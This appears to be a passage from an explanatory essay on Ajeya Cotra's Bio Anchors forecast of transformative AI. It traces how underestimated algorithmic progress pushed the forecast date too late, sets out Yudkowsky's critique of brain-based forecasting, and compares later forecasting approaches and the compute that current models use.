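None of these runs was affordable in 2020. At her optimistic figure of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon run would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, thousands of times the yearly output of the world economy. To make such runs affordable, chips had to get cheaper, spending had to rise and algorithms had to improve. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the model gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, with a 15% chance by 2036.

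### The input that went wrong

Few forecasters now expect transformative AI to take until the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked why the forecast had gone wrong. He drew on a review by John Crox, which compared the inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model with Epoch AI's data and companies' plans. Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, though they left out the growing length of training runs. They greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

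| Growth per year | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Physical training compute | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 is the value that makes the other two assumptions consistent. The shortfall in algorithms accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured in orders of magnitude.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a benchmark, but that nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.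 Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's accuracy having been an easy target.

In a simplified version of the model, the medium-horizon training run would take 11 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute | Years from mid-2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 | 20 | 2040 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate without the slowdown | 4.7 | 16 | Late 2036 |
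| Observed rate for algorithms only | 8.3 | 12 | 2032 |
| All observed rates | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

Cotra's median was ten years later than the top row because she expected spending to grow more slowly after the mid-2020s and capped the total gain from algorithms. The cap for the medium-horizon anchor was three orders of magnitude by 2100. At a factor of 3 a year, the industry has already reached it. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's version of the model, which also includes AI speeding up AI research, the result was 2030.

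Alexander finds it encouraging that correcting one or two inputs gives a date that "matches the current vibes". That is a weak test, because it compares one forecast with other forecasts. The growth rate is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the simplified model gives 2027.

Measuring the largest training runs on Cotra's own scale gives a better test. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, these runs now use about 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth in physical compute, combined with a factor of 3 for algorithms, would put them at 10^31. Both figures are well past the lifetime anchor's median, and the higher one has reached the short-horizon median. The world economy isn't growing ten times faster, so the lifetime anchor now looks too low. The short-horizon anchor is only starting to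 be tested.

Alexander argues that the short horizon is already ruled out because models can do tasks that take people hours and still fall short of AGI. But Cotra's horizon concerns the feedback a model gets in training, not the length of the tasks it can finish. Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token, with feedback on each prediction, yet the trained model can work for hours. That looks more like the carry-over from short tasks to long ones that Cotra thought possible.

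### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected brain-based forecasting altogether in the 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Scott Alexander explained the dispute the following year in *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky mainly argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that you can infer very little about what one needs from what the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts, and he thinks the brain's FLOP/s is no better a basis for a forecast. In his view, how much computation a mind needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing, which can't be measured by counting synapses.

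He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete, because if the known methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then.

One defence treats the brain's compute as an upper limit on what human-level AI needs. Machines will match the brain when they have as much compute if evolution found the best possible algorithm, and can do so with less if it didn't. This argument works only if engineers can find an algorithm as good as evolution's, which is in doubt. The largest computers passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 about 20 years ago without producing human-level AI.

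Alexander defends the method by arguing that progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and that effective compute has been a useful way to measure it. The entirely new approach that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, although he was right that 2050 was too late. Alexander also points out that the strangest anchors barely affect the forecast date, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date.

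A 2026 rejoinder to Alexander uses that last point against him. Multiplying rough guesses can work well when each guess is nearly right. Five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give an answer wrong by a factor of about five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, averaging won't correct the result. The rejoinder argues that a method that produced an anchor based mostly on worms' nervous systems should have cast doubt on the other anchors too, even if the worms' contribution cancelled out.

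The rejoinder also disputes the claim that nothing new came along, arguing that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. One reader replied that reasoning models were a one-off gain of perhaps two years, because ever-longer answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

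Reasoning changed which kind of compute matters, and Bio Anchors had no input for that kind. But reasoning models are still large Transformers trained with enormous amounts of compute, so Cotra's main variable remains relevant.

Another worry is that the model can produce almost any date, depending on its inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalls changing Cotra's inputs to values he believed and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people who use a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions. His experience suggests that the model can help show which inputs people disagree about, but if its output matches someone's expectations, that is not evidence for either.

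### How efficient is a 2020 algorithm?

David Schneider-Joseph makes Yudkowsky's objection more precise in a comment about Cotra's allowance for how much less efficient the models of 2020 were than the brain. As Alexander quotes him in *Open Thread 422*, Cotra put this at about 2.5 OOM, give or take one, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines, which are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. Her report's calculation of training compute uses an allowance of only one OOM.

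Schneider-Joseph notes that most of these comparisons don't depend on the algorithms of 2020, so making them in 2000 or 2040 would give a similar answer. Yet the forecast treats the result as specific to 2020 and counts algorithmic progress from that year.

The choice of year has a large effect. Attaching the same allowance to the algorithms of 2000 would add 20 years of progress. That would reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 190 even at Cotra's slow rate of 1.3 times a year, and by a factor of more than a billion at 3 times a year. A forecaster can't determine the right year from the comparison with kidneys and leaves.

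An error in the allowance also affects training compute in two ways, through the model's size and the number of examples it needs. A model that needs ten times as many FLOP/s has ten times as many parameters and so needs about six times as many examples, which raises training compute about 60-fold. This moves the date by 3.2 years at the assumed growth rate and 1.7 years at the observed one.

### Forecasts without a brain estimate

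Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, gets its target from language models themselves. Imagine a judge reading a text and trying to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence. If L is the model's loss and U is the unavoidable part, a perfect judge needs on average

tokens = ln(odds) / (L − U)

to become confident at the given odds. For odds of 100 to 1 and an avoidable loss of 0.25, that is about 18 tokens. Cutting the avoidable loss to 0.0025 raises it to about 1,800. The forecaster picks a length, such as a scientific paper, and uses a scaling law to find the training compute at which the model's text could pass for a person's over that length. A model that can imitate researchers so well should also be able to do their work.

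This approach replaces guesses about synapses with measurable quantities, but it extrapolates a scaling law across many orders of magnitude. Its standard is also stricter than necessary, since a program can do excellent research in a style that is clearly not human. And it infers capability from pretraining loss, although reasoning models improved greatly while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

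The AI Futures model, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, uses task length instead. METR measures how long people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. The AI Futures team relates this "time horizon" to effective compute and extends the trend to estimate when the horizon will be long enough for AI to take over the programming in AI research. The team then models how that automation would speed up further progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, which also include automation, kept the Bio Anchors method for estimating the training compute needed for AGI.

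The target horizon is still a guess. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the team thought AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself. If the horizon were eight working hours today and doubled every five months, it would reach a month of work in nearly two years and three months of work in about two and a half years. Those dates are much closer together than the dates from different brain estimates. The main risk is that METR's test tasks are tidier than real research, so a model with a one-month horizon on them may not be able to do a month of a researcher's job.

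### From throughput to capability

Current models can be compared directly with the brain estimate. They write software and produce important new results in mathematics. OpenAI estimates that they complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They remain less reliable on longer tasks. When Alexander wrote in February 2026, the limit on task length was close to one day.

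Running them takes surprisingly little computing speed. By the 2N rule, producing 100 tokens a second takes these rates:

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| Largest Llama 3 (2024) | 405 billion | 8 × 10^13 |
| Beam (2026) | 23.4 billion | 4.7 × 10^12 |
| A hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^14 |

Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but even a model with a trillion active parameters would need only a fiftieth of the 10^16 FLOP/s that Cotra expected a transformative model to use. Capability also hasn't tracked the rate in the last column. Beam does coding and reasoning work far beyond GPT-3's abilities with less than a seventh of the FLOP per token.

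That difference shrinks when a model reasons at length. If Beam writes ten times as many tokens to answer a question, it uses slightly more compute than GPT-3 would. Heavy users also run many copies at once. Some OpenAI researchers' agents cost 23,000 dollars a day, which would rent about 380 H100s if each cost 2.50 dollars an hour. Their combined peak would be almost 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is an upper estimate, since list prices include profit. The computing speed behind today's AI work therefore ranges from about 1/2,000 of 10^16 FLOP/s to perhaps 40 times 10^16 FLOP/s, depending on how people use it.

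More throughput improves a given model's results by allowing longer reasoning or more attempts, but it predicts little about differences between models. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency predict those differences better, because they help determine what a model has learned before anyone runs it.

In November 2011, Japan's K computer became the first machine to sustain 10^16 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer test, matching the brain estimate. At that speed, it would have taken about a year to perform the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that trained GPT-3. Nobody could have trained GPT-3 on it in 2011, because researchers had not yet invented the Transformer, which came in 2017, or learned how much language models gain from scale.
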